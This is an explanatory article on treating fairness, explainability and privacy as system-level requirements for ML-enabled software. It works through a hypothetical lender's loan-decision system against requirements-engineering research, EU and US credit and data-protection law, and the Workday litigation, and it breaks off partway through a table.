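# Fairness, explainability and privacy as system-level requirements for software with machine learning, and who is responsible for them

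## What a non-functional requirement is, and what changes when software contains machine learning

A software requirement is a statement of what software must do or of a property it must have, such as speed, security or reliability. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that involves finding requirements, writing them down and checking the finished product against them. Fairness, explainability and privacy have become more prominent as more software contains machine learning components, whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data and not from rules that a programmer wrote.

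*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ML-enabled system" for software that needs at least one machine-learned component to do its job. The whole system affects the people who deal with it. For example, whether a lender treats a loan applicant fairly depends on everything that happens between her filling in the form and receiving the lender's letter. Practitioners nonetheless tend to consider only the trained model when they define and test qualities such as fairness.

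### A lender's decision system

Suppose a lender decides on personal loans with an ML-enabled system. The lender is hypothetical, and so are all details about it. An application goes through the following stages:

1. The applicant fills in an online form with her income, employment, existing debts and the amount she wants.
2. A fraud-screening model, which the lender bought from a supplier, produces a fraud score. The lender receives the scores but has no access to the supplier's training data.
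3. A credit model, which the lender's own data scientists built from records of past loans, estimates the probability that the applicant will repay.
4. Ordinary code applies fixed approval rules, such as a limit on debts as a share of income, and compares the credit model's estimate with a threshold.
5. A human reviewer decides the cases with a high fraud score and those close to the threshold.
6. The lender sends a decision letter with the outcome and, after a refusal, the reasons.
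7. The system stores applications, scores, decisions and later repayments in logs, and the data scientists use the logs to retrain the credit model.

The model team is the data scientists who build the credit model. The product team builds and owns the product around it, from the form to the letter.

### Functional and non-functional requirements

A functional requirement concerns what a system does: the functions it performs, the data it needs for them, and its reaction to a given input. An example is "The system shall calculate the monthly instalment from the amount, the interest rate and the term". People broadly agree on what a functional requirement is, but when Glinz surveyed definitions of "non-functional requirement" in *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), he found no consensus after more than twenty years of use. Some definitions included constraints and others left them out,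 and one was so vague that in his view it "could mean almost anything".

His own definition of a non-functional requirement is "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". An attribute is either a performance requirement, about timing, speed, volume or throughput, or a requirement for a specific quality such as reliability or usability. For example, the loan form may have to respond within two seconds. A constraint rules out solutions that would otherwise satisfy all the other requirements, and its origin may be physical, cultural or legal. An example is a rule that the lender must keep applicants' data inside one country. The *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* from the International Requirements Engineering Board (IREB), which certifies requirements engineers, keeps nearly the same wording and defines a non-functional requirement as a quality requirement or a constraint.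 Habibullah (2025), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, drops constraints to concentrate on qualities. The wider definition is more useful for fairness and privacy because many of those requirements come from law.

The two kinds of requirement are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest, because the same need can be written in several ways. In Glinz's security example, a team may write that the system shall prevent unauthorised access to customer data, that the probability of a successful unauthorised access shall be below one in 100,000, or that the database shall admit only users with a valid name and password. Under the older definitions, the last wording turns a non-functional requirement into a functional one. Glinz instead classifies a requirement by the reason someone had for stating it, whatever its wording. On that view, "the credit model shall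 not use the applicant's sex as an input" is a non-functional requirement if the lender wrote it for fairness, even though it reads like an instruction about data.

However, the wording of a requirement affects how it can be tested. Engineers can test or formally verify a requirement that describes concrete operations, and they can measure one that contains a quantity. According to Glinz, they cannot directly verify a purely qualitative requirement such as "decisions shall be fair". As a substitute, they can try a prototype, break the goal into smaller ones, derive a metric from it, or have stakeholders judge the running system. Adding a number is easy for performance, because everyone agrees to measure it in time, volume, and volume per unit of time. No other attribute has such agreed measures. Anyone writing a fairness requirement therefore has to get the stakeholders to agree on what to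 measure before engineers can test it, and the stakeholders may want different things.

In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) review interview studies in which practitioners described non-functional requirements as vague, seldom quantified and hard to test. In one study, software architects claimed to have met most of these requirements by the end of a project, although they had validated only a few kinds. The three researchers then examined 11 specifications from five companies, in fields such as finance and railways. They split compound requirements into single ones, which gave them 530 that the companies had labelled non-functional or as a quality. They found that 75% of these described how the system behaves, while the rest concerned how engineers represent or build it, for instance which programming language they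 use. Two of the researchers classified the requirements together, so the exact percentage depends on their judgement. If most of these requirements describe behaviour, as a fairness requirement about who gets loans does, the label "non-functional" is a poor reason to leave them untested.

### What machine learning changes

In conventional software, an engineer writes the program and the computer applies it to an input. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, contrasts this with machine learning, where an algorithm searches a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure over the training examples. Nobody writes the resulting program. A programmer can trace a miscalculated instalment in the loan system to a faulty line of code, but if the credit model underrates self-employed applicants, the cause may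 be that the lender made few loans to such people in the past. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a specification learned from data, so a system can behave incorrectly even when its code is technically correct.

A formula from requirements engineering helps to locate the difficulty. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, take it from the earlier work of Zave and Jackson:

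D, S ⊨ R

Here R stands for the requirements, which are what stakeholders want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which is what the machine must do. D stands for the domain assumptions, the facts about the surroundings that the engineers rely on. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever D and S both hold, R holds as well. For the lender, R might include "people who can afford a loan can get one", and D might include "applicants state their income correctly" and "next year's applicants resemble those of past years". An ordinary program has a written S, but when software has a learned component, S is only partly written down and D includes assumptions about the training data that perhaps nobody has stated.

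Bennaceur and colleagues tested the consequences on a simulated car with two parts, a learned component that detects pedestrians and a conventional controller that brakes when it receives a detection. They varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and walking direction. The car failed to brake in some scenarios with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. After such a failure, engineers can change S (for example, by retraining the detector or moving a threshold), restate R more precisely, or revise D to exclude extreme fog from the conditions for which they built the car. Revising D is legitimate for fog but deserves suspicion in other cases. For example, a lender that declares self-employed applicants out of scope satisfies the formula without helping those applicants.

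A second change is in what counts as passing a test. The instalment calculation is either right or wrong, but even a good credit model is wrong about some applicants, so testing has to measure how often it is wrong and about whom. A practitioner in the survey by Lewis and colleagues said that software tests pass or fail, whereas testing a model often means looking at a distribution of results, which makes it important that the test data are representative. A requirement on a machine learning component needs an acceptance criterion, which is a measurable condition with a threshold and a named test population. "The model shall be 90% accurate" is incomplete because it does not specify which applicants. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), teams working with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly write requirements as tests, using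 reference datasets, scoring rubrics and threshold policies that they run throughout the system's life.

*The Product Beyond the Model* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 30 open-source products that contain machine learning, among them a plant-identification app and a video-conferencing system. The average product had 23,000 lines of machine-learning code and 971,000 lines of other code, a ratio of roughly one to forty. That ratio is not necessarily typical, because the researchers deliberately picked some very large products, and lines of code are a poor measure of influence on a decision. The findings about structure are more relevant to the lender. The model was an optional extra in 13 products and the core of 11. Eighteen products used more than one model, though mostly for independent tasks, and 13 relied only on models from third parties. Only five acted on a prediction automatically,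 while the others displayed it or asked the user to confirm it. It is therefore ordinary for such software to use a third-party model, to contain several models, or to leave the final decision to a person.

The parts also affect one another over time. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) listed hidden feedback loops, data dependencies and changes in the external world among the risks that designers of machine-learning systems should account for. The loan system has a feedback loop because the lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The logs used for each round of retraining therefore contain repayment outcomes only for applicants whom earlier decisions approved, and testing the credit model on those logs would not show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

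### Data, model and system

A requirement on an ML-enabled system can apply at three scopes. A data-level requirement covers the data that the model learns from or works on, a model-level requirement covers the trained model, and a system-level requirement covers the behaviour of the whole product in use. For the loan system, a concern about fairness between women and men leads to a different requirement at each scope, and each requirement needs different evidence.

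| Scope | Fairness requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training records contain enough loans to women and to men, with repayment recorded in the same way for both | The records, and knowledge of how the lender collected them |
| Model | The credit model's estimates are as accurate for women as for men | The model, and test cases with known outcomes |
| System | Women and men who are equally able to repay are equally likely to get a loan | Final decisions, including the reviewer's, and a way to judge who was able to repay |

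A lender can meet the data-level and model-level requirements and still miss the system-level one, because the fraud screen, the fixed rules and the reviewer also affect the outcome. This requires a broad definition of "system". IREB's glossary allows a system to include software, hardware, people and organisational aspects, and on that reading the reviewer is part of the loan system rather than a user of it.

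Decomposition means dividing a system-level requirement into requirements on components. Lewis and her colleagues examined which qualities can be decomposed. They gathered 163 quality attributes from international standards and earlier studies, merged them into 80 groups, and asked where an engineer could test each group. Ten groups made sense only for the whole system. Forty-four could be tested on a component, and 40 of those were also system qualities that place demands on the component. Fairness is one of these 40. The model team can test the credit model for fairness, but what they should test for depends on the product. Lewis and her colleagues criticise ISO 25059, the international standard for the quality of AI systems, for mixing system-level and component-level attributes. For example, it includes whether a product can share its environment with other products without harming them,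 which a model developer cannot check in isolation.

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, used a finer division into training data, learning algorithm, trained model, results, and whole system. For each of 19 qualities, they judged which of these elements a requirement could sensibly apply to. All 19 made sense for the whole system and 18 for the model, but only 11 for the training data. Fairness applied to every element, and explainability to all except training data. Repeatability applied only to the results and the whole system because, they argued, when a measurement varies, the results vary and the model does not. For the lender, "results" is ambiguous because it could mean the model's credit score or the system's refusal. The coarser division into data, model and system avoids this ambiguity.

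The scoping is a starting point, as the researchers themselves say. They relied on their own experience and on the titles and abstracts of samples of 50 to 100 publications per quality, and settled disagreements in meetings. They left out privacy because it had 6,388 search results and they had chosen to look mainly at qualities with fewer than 1,200. Some of their verdicts also follow from the definitions they began with. They define explainability as the extent to which people can explain a system's internal mechanics in human terms, which excludes training data because data have no internal mechanics. But a refused applicant who asks why the model rates her occupation so low may well need to be told something about the data.

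### Fairness, explainability and privacy

As a working definition, a system is fair if it does not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on the basis of which the law or the requirement forbids unfair treatment. The short definitions in the literature leave much unspecified. Habibullah and colleagues define fairness as the ability of a system "to operate in a fair and unbiased manner", which is circular. Lewis and colleagues ask that a component's results not be biased towards certain populations, and give race, gender and income as examples of protected attributes. A lender cannot treat income as a protected attribute without qualification, because it needs income to judge whether someone can repay. Each product therefore needs its own list of protected attributes, with a reason for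 every entry.

Explainability is a system's ability to give someone the information they need to understand a decision, or how the system reaches its decisions. Habibullah and colleagues define it in terms of internal mechanics, and Lewis and colleagues in terms of information that can explain a model's outputs. An engineer could provide either without the other. Neither definition names an addressee, the person or role the explanation is meant for. This is a serious gap in the loan system, because the applicant and the reviewer need different explanations. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and perhaps what she could change. The reviewer has a few minutes to decide whether to trust the score in a borderline case.

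Privacy concerns what information a system collects about people, what its owner uses it for, who can see it and for how long, and what others can infer from the system's outputs. Component-level definitions cover only what others can infer from outputs. Habibullah and colleagues call an algorithm private if someone observing its output cannot tell whether a specific person's information was used in the computation. Lewis and colleagues require that nobody can map a component's outputs to personally identifying information in its inputs. A credit model could satisfy both definitions even if the loan system's logs stored every application in full and any employee with database access could read them.

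## Legal duties behind the requirements, and the companies they bind

Most of the laws behind these requirements regulate what happens to a person, such as a refusal of credit, or what a company does with information about her, and they specify who is legally responsible. Few require a company to build a fair or explainable model. Suppose the lender offers loans in both the European Union and the United States. EU law governs its handling of personal data and, from late 2027, the design of its credit-scoring system. US law mainly governs the grounds on which it may refuse credit and the reasons it must give for a refusal.

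### Data protection: the whole process, from form to logs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. The lender is the controller for its loan applications. A supplier that computes fraud scores only on the lender's instructions is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract that binds it to those instructions. If the supplier also keeps applicants' data to improve the product it sells to others, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself.

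Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must build in technical and organisational measures that put the GDPR's principles into effect, such as data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than the purpose needs. The default settings must limit how much data the controller collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. In the loan system, these limits concern the questions on the form, the employees' access to the logs and the date of deletion. None of them is a property of the trained model, so the lender cannot meet Article 25 by proving that its credit model leaks nothing. The article does not bind a company merely because it produces software. A recital, which explains the law without creating duties, only encourages producers to take data protection into account, and the lender has to choose products that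 allow it to comply.

Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The listed cases include one that closely fits the lender, a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In the assessment, the controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. The controller must review the assessment when the risk changes, for instance if the lender starts using fraud scores for a new purpose.

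Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article still allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

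The lender refuses applicants far below its threshold without human review, so Article 22 covers those refusals. The cases that go to the reviewer are less clear. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities asked for review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and said that a token gesture would not count. A reviewer who confirms every score in a few seconds would therefore leave the decision "solely automated", even if the documented process includes human review.

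### When a score is already a decision

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the probability that someone will repay is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, performing or ending a contract. Companies that sell scores had argued that they only supply information and that their customers decide, but the Court rejected this for credit scores. In the case, a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was too low.

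The Court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank usually would not have one.

The judgment concerned creditworthiness, but its reasoning may also apply to the fraud screen. If the lender's reviewer refuses nearly everyone with a high fraud score, the supplier may be making automated decisions about these people, at least if it is itself a controller. If it is only a processor, the duty stays with the lender. In either case, whether the score counts as an automated decision depends on how the reviewer uses it, which the supplier cannot learn by examining its own model.

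In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what the applicant can then demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that the controller might tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A controller that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs that secrecy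 against the customer's right to the information.

The words "actually applied" matter in a system with several stages. If the fixed limit on debts caused the refusal, explaining how the credit model weighs income would not answer the applicant's question, even if the explanation were perfectly accurate.

The EU's second Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, goes further for loans. It requires member states to apply new national rules from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask the creditor for human intervention, which includes an explanation, a chance to give their view and a review of the decision. This right applies even if a human reviewer was involved in the assessment, because the rule does not limit it to "solely" automated processing.

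### Which parts of the AI Act apply in December 2026

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets duties according to the risk of an AI system's use. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, one group of which is listed by use in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies someone a loan as an example.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, moved the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The legislators said they delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July, and the rest of the Act kept its general application date of 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025),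 a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. In December 2026 the lender is therefore preparing for the duties on data governance, transparency, human oversight and fundamental-rights assessment, but does not yet have to meet them.

It may not have to meet them in 2027 either. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A recital in the original Act equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The lender's regular retraining of its credit model on new logs might not count as significant, but adding a new source of data or a new use for the scores probably would. A lender that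 relies on this exemption needs a record of its system's design on 1 December 2027 to show later that nothing significant has changed.

The start date for the right to an explanation is harder to determine, but on a plain reading it is still 2 August 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date before the AI Act was amended. The Digital Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and the right is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to the right.

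However, Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. The exemption for existing systems also refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, which would include Article 86. An applicant therefore probably cannot yet rely on Article 86 against the lender. This makes little practical difference for now, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive provide much of the same protection.

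### What the AI Act will demand of a credit system

Point 5(b) of Annex III, which Glacis' *Annex III Classification* quotes in full, covers AI systems meant to judge people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. It therefore covers the lender's credit model but not the bought fraud screen, if the screen is considered on its own.

DLA Piper (2026) says this classification is a significant focus for banks, which already work under strict rules on such models. The boundary depends on a system's purpose, not its technique. William Fry, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines treat life and health insurance differently. Under them, a system for pricing such insurance remains high-risk even if it can also support fraud detection, unless the fraud function is properly a separate system with its own purpose. For the lender, the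 exception protects a score it uses to detect fraud, but offers little protection for a "fraud score" that it also uses to judge who will repay.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the amended text of the main duties. These duties apply to different things.

Article 10, on data governance, imposes a data-level duty. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The provider must record where the data came from and what the data are assumed to measure. It must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The feedback loop in the lender's logs fits that description.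 A separate article permits providers to use sensitive data to look for these biases, under strict conditions.

Article 13 requires transparency towards the deployer, the company that uses the system, not towards the applicant. The provider must give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the metrics used to measure that accuracy, and circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for specific groups and include information that helps to explain outputs. Instructions that meet these requirements could still be of no use to a rejected applicant.

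Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither company can meet this duty alone. Even a well-trained reviewer cannot oversee the system effectively if managers penalise every override, or if the system gives a score without any indication of its limits.

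Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Financial institutions can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

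Before first using a credit-scoring system, the deployer must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. This is the most clearly system-level duty in the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer may reuse or refer to relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment.

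Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that deployers will begin these checks on 2 December 2027. He also describes a Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. It rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and does not average across rights. If lenders adopted it, strong privacy protection could not offset a serious risk of discrimination.

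Finally, Article 86 requires the deployer to give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this duty also covers decisions in which a person took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. In the loan system, Article 86 would cover the reviewer's refusals as well as the automatic ones.

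### Provider, deployer and the step from one to the other

Under the AI Act, the provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use, so the lender, whose data scientists built the credit model, is both provider and deployer of the credit-scoring system. A lender that bought a finished scoring system would normally be only the deployer, and the seller would have to meet the duties on data and design.

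Article 25 lists three ways in which a deployer can turn into the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification to the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is a realistic danger for the lender. Suppose its data scientists notice that applicants with high fraud scores also tend to default, and add the fraud score to the credit model's inputs. The lender is now using a product sold for detecting fraud to assess creditworthiness. This makes the lender the provider of the fraud model in its new role, with duties that include data governance, although it has never seen the data the supplier used to train the model.

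The Act partly addresses this problem. The original provider is no longer treated as the provider, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this cooperation includes supplying technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, sharing information about known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the lender with all the provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help. Adding the extra input could change the company's legal position more than any other modification the model team makes, even though the team may see it as a small experiment.

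### US credit law: reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also protects applicants whose income comes from public assistance. A US lender may therefore consider the amount of an applicant's income, but must be careful about how its model treats the source.

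A creditor that refuses an application must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the creditor to give the principal reasons and to be specific. Saying that she failed to meet internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered, although the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the letter may give "length of employment" as a reason without stating how many years would have been enough. The Court of Justice expects a fuller explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

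The duty applies to the decision, and the commentary specifically covers systems that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone leads to refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses her, the reasons must come from what that person considered. If her score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and a person then refuses her, the reasons must come from both. The lender's reviewer handles such a band, so an explanation tool connected only to the credit model would produce an incomplete letter for every borderline refusal.

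The creditor owes this notice even if it does not understand its own model. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a creditor from this duty. The same reasoning applies to scores the creditor buys. If a high fraud score is a principal reason for a refusal, the creditor needs the underlying factors from its supplier, because "fraud score too high" is hardly more specific than "credit score too low".

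### Disparate impact after the federal retreat

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage without sufficient justification. The commentary to Regulation B long recognized that creditors might be liable for disparate impact. The claimant must first show that a practice has a disproportionate effect. The creditor can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need, but it still loses if a less harmful alternative would serve that need equally well. The practice can be anything in the process, including a fixed rule or a reviewer's habits, so the test covers the outcomes of the whole system.

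In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases as low a priority as the law allows. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state in Regulation B that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. The Bureau appears to have adopted that change in April 2026, effective from July, and lenders should confirm the wording in force before they drop a requirement.

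Outcome testing is still useful after the change. An agency cannot amend a statute, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has required federal judges to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. Disparate treatment remains unlawful, and a lender that knowingly uses a stand-in for a protected attribute risks such a claim. State law also still applies. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts 2.5 million dollars to settle allegations about its automated underwriting. The state's attorney general alleged that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact, that a fixed rule had refused applicants because of their immigration status, and that some refusal letters had given inaccurate reasons. No court tested these allegations, but they indicate what an enforcer examines, and two of the three concern parts of the system outside the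 model.

### Colorado's changing AI law

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions, such as those on loans. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to carry out impact assessments, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

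Colorado appears to have replaced the 2024 act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, in May 2026, before the act's main duties began. The new law centres on notice, explanation and human review, and appears to take effect on 1 January 2027. If it did replace the act, the state has dropped the general duty of care against discrimination and kept duties on explanation and review that resemble those in EU law. The lender should check the published statute before it writes requirements for Colorado.

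### What a contract can move to the supplier

A contract can settle who pays and who provides information, but it cannot change whom the law holds responsible towards the applicant or the regulator. A lender whose refusal letter omits a principal reason for the refusal has broken Regulation B, even if the supplier had promised to provide that reason and did not. The lender may then claim compensation from the supplier, but the applicant's claim is still against the lender. The GDPR treats damages similarly. If a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same harm, the person harmed can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

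The AI Act will make one such contract compulsory. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, component or service for it must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty finable. Large companies face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before the Omnibus, a supplier that refused to cooperate faced no specific fine at EU level.

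Article 25(4) may cover the fraud screen, depending on whether the screen is part of the lender's credit-decision system. The lender could argue that it is, because a high score changes how the application proceeds. The supplier could reply that the screen is a separate system, sold for a purpose that Annex III expressly excludes. The duty starts only in December 2027, so no authority has had to decide this yet. The lender would do better to negotiate the terms now than to rely on winning this argument. It needs at least the main factors behind each score, error rates for the groups in its own market, notice before the supplier changes the model, and permission to test. It should also secure compensation for fines and claims that the supplier causes, as far as national law allows.

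### Can the vendor be liable itself? Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on this question is against Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. In 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned him down. He claimed that the company's algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

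In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal employment laws extend to an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring. Lin rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's account is true and decides only whether the law would give him a remedy if he proved it.

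Her later rulings have also been procedural. On 16 May 2025 she preliminarily certified a group claim for age discrimination, so that other applicants could learn of it and join. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The surviving claims include those under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called that position "odd" for a company based in California, since it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

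Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest step, two filings that Workday made on 10 November 2026. In one, the company opposes nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the judge to dissolve the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It points out that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

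No judge or jury has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact the employers' agent. But the rulings establish that a vendor cannot always get such a case dismissed at the start by arguing that its customers are responsible. Workday's argument about configuration has some force, because the same component can have different effects in different employers' systems, which makes it harder for thousands of applicants to prove their claims with common evidence. The argument does not rule out the vendor's responsibility for a particular configuration.

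The case does not settle whether the fraud-model supplier is liable. The agency theory rests on the wording of employment law, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, whom Regulation B defines as those who regularly participate in credit decisions. A supplier that only returns a score has a good argument that it does not participate. The argument is weaker if the supplier also sets the cut-off above which the lender rejects people without review.

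### The duties on the lender and on its supplier

The table assumes that the lender built its own credit model, uses the fraud score only to detect fraud, and decides every application itself.

| Duty | What it attaches to | Lender | Fraud-model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: protection by design, impact assessment | All processing of applicants' data | Bound now, as controller | Must follow instructions and assist as processor; bound as controller for any use of its own |
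| GDPR: automated decisions and their explanation | The decision, or a score that largely determines it | Bound now | Possibly bound, if it is a controller and the lender draws strongly on its score |
| Consumer Credit Directive: explanation and human review | The creditworthiness assessment | Bound through national law, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026 | Not bound |
| AI Act: data governance, transparency to deployers, design for oversight | Data and system design | Bound from 2 December 2027 as provider, unless the exemption for existing systems applies | Not bound while its product serves only to detect fraud |
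| AI Act: trained overseers, monitoring, fundamental-rights assessment | The system in use | Bound from 2 December 2027 as deployer, with the same exemption | Not bound |
| AI Act: individual explanation | The decision | Formally in application since 2 August 2026, but probably not yet enforceable | Not bound |
| AI Act: written agreement on information and access | The relation between the companies | Bound from 2 December 2027 | Bound from the same date if its model counts as part of the credit system |
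| Equal Credit Opportunity Act: specific reasons for refusal | The decision, including the reviewer's part | Bound now | Not bound unless it takes part in credit decisions |
| US anti-discrimination law | Treatment of applicants and, under some state laws, outcomes | Bound now | Unsettled; depends on its role and on the statute |
| Colorado: notice, explanation, human review | The decision | Apparently from 1 January 2027 | Depends on the published text |

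## From a concern or a legal duty to a testable written requirement

Legal duties are rarely specific enough for engineers to test. Regulation B requires the lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, and US law forbids it from treating women worse than men because of their sex, but neither specifies a measurement, a sample of applicants or a pass mark. Someone at the lender has to supply these. The same is true for a concern raised by a customer, an employee or the board.

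### From a vague sentence to a requirement

Suppose the lender's board has adopted the principle "applicants must be treated fairly". To make it testable, the product team has to settle ten points. The table shows one way to do this for sex discrimination, with invented figures.

| Step | Question | Entry for the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what demands this? | The ban on sex discrimination in credit; complaints from customers |
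| Concern | What could go wrong? | The lender refuses women who could afford a loan more often than such men |
| Affected people | Who would suffer? | Women who apply for a personal loan |
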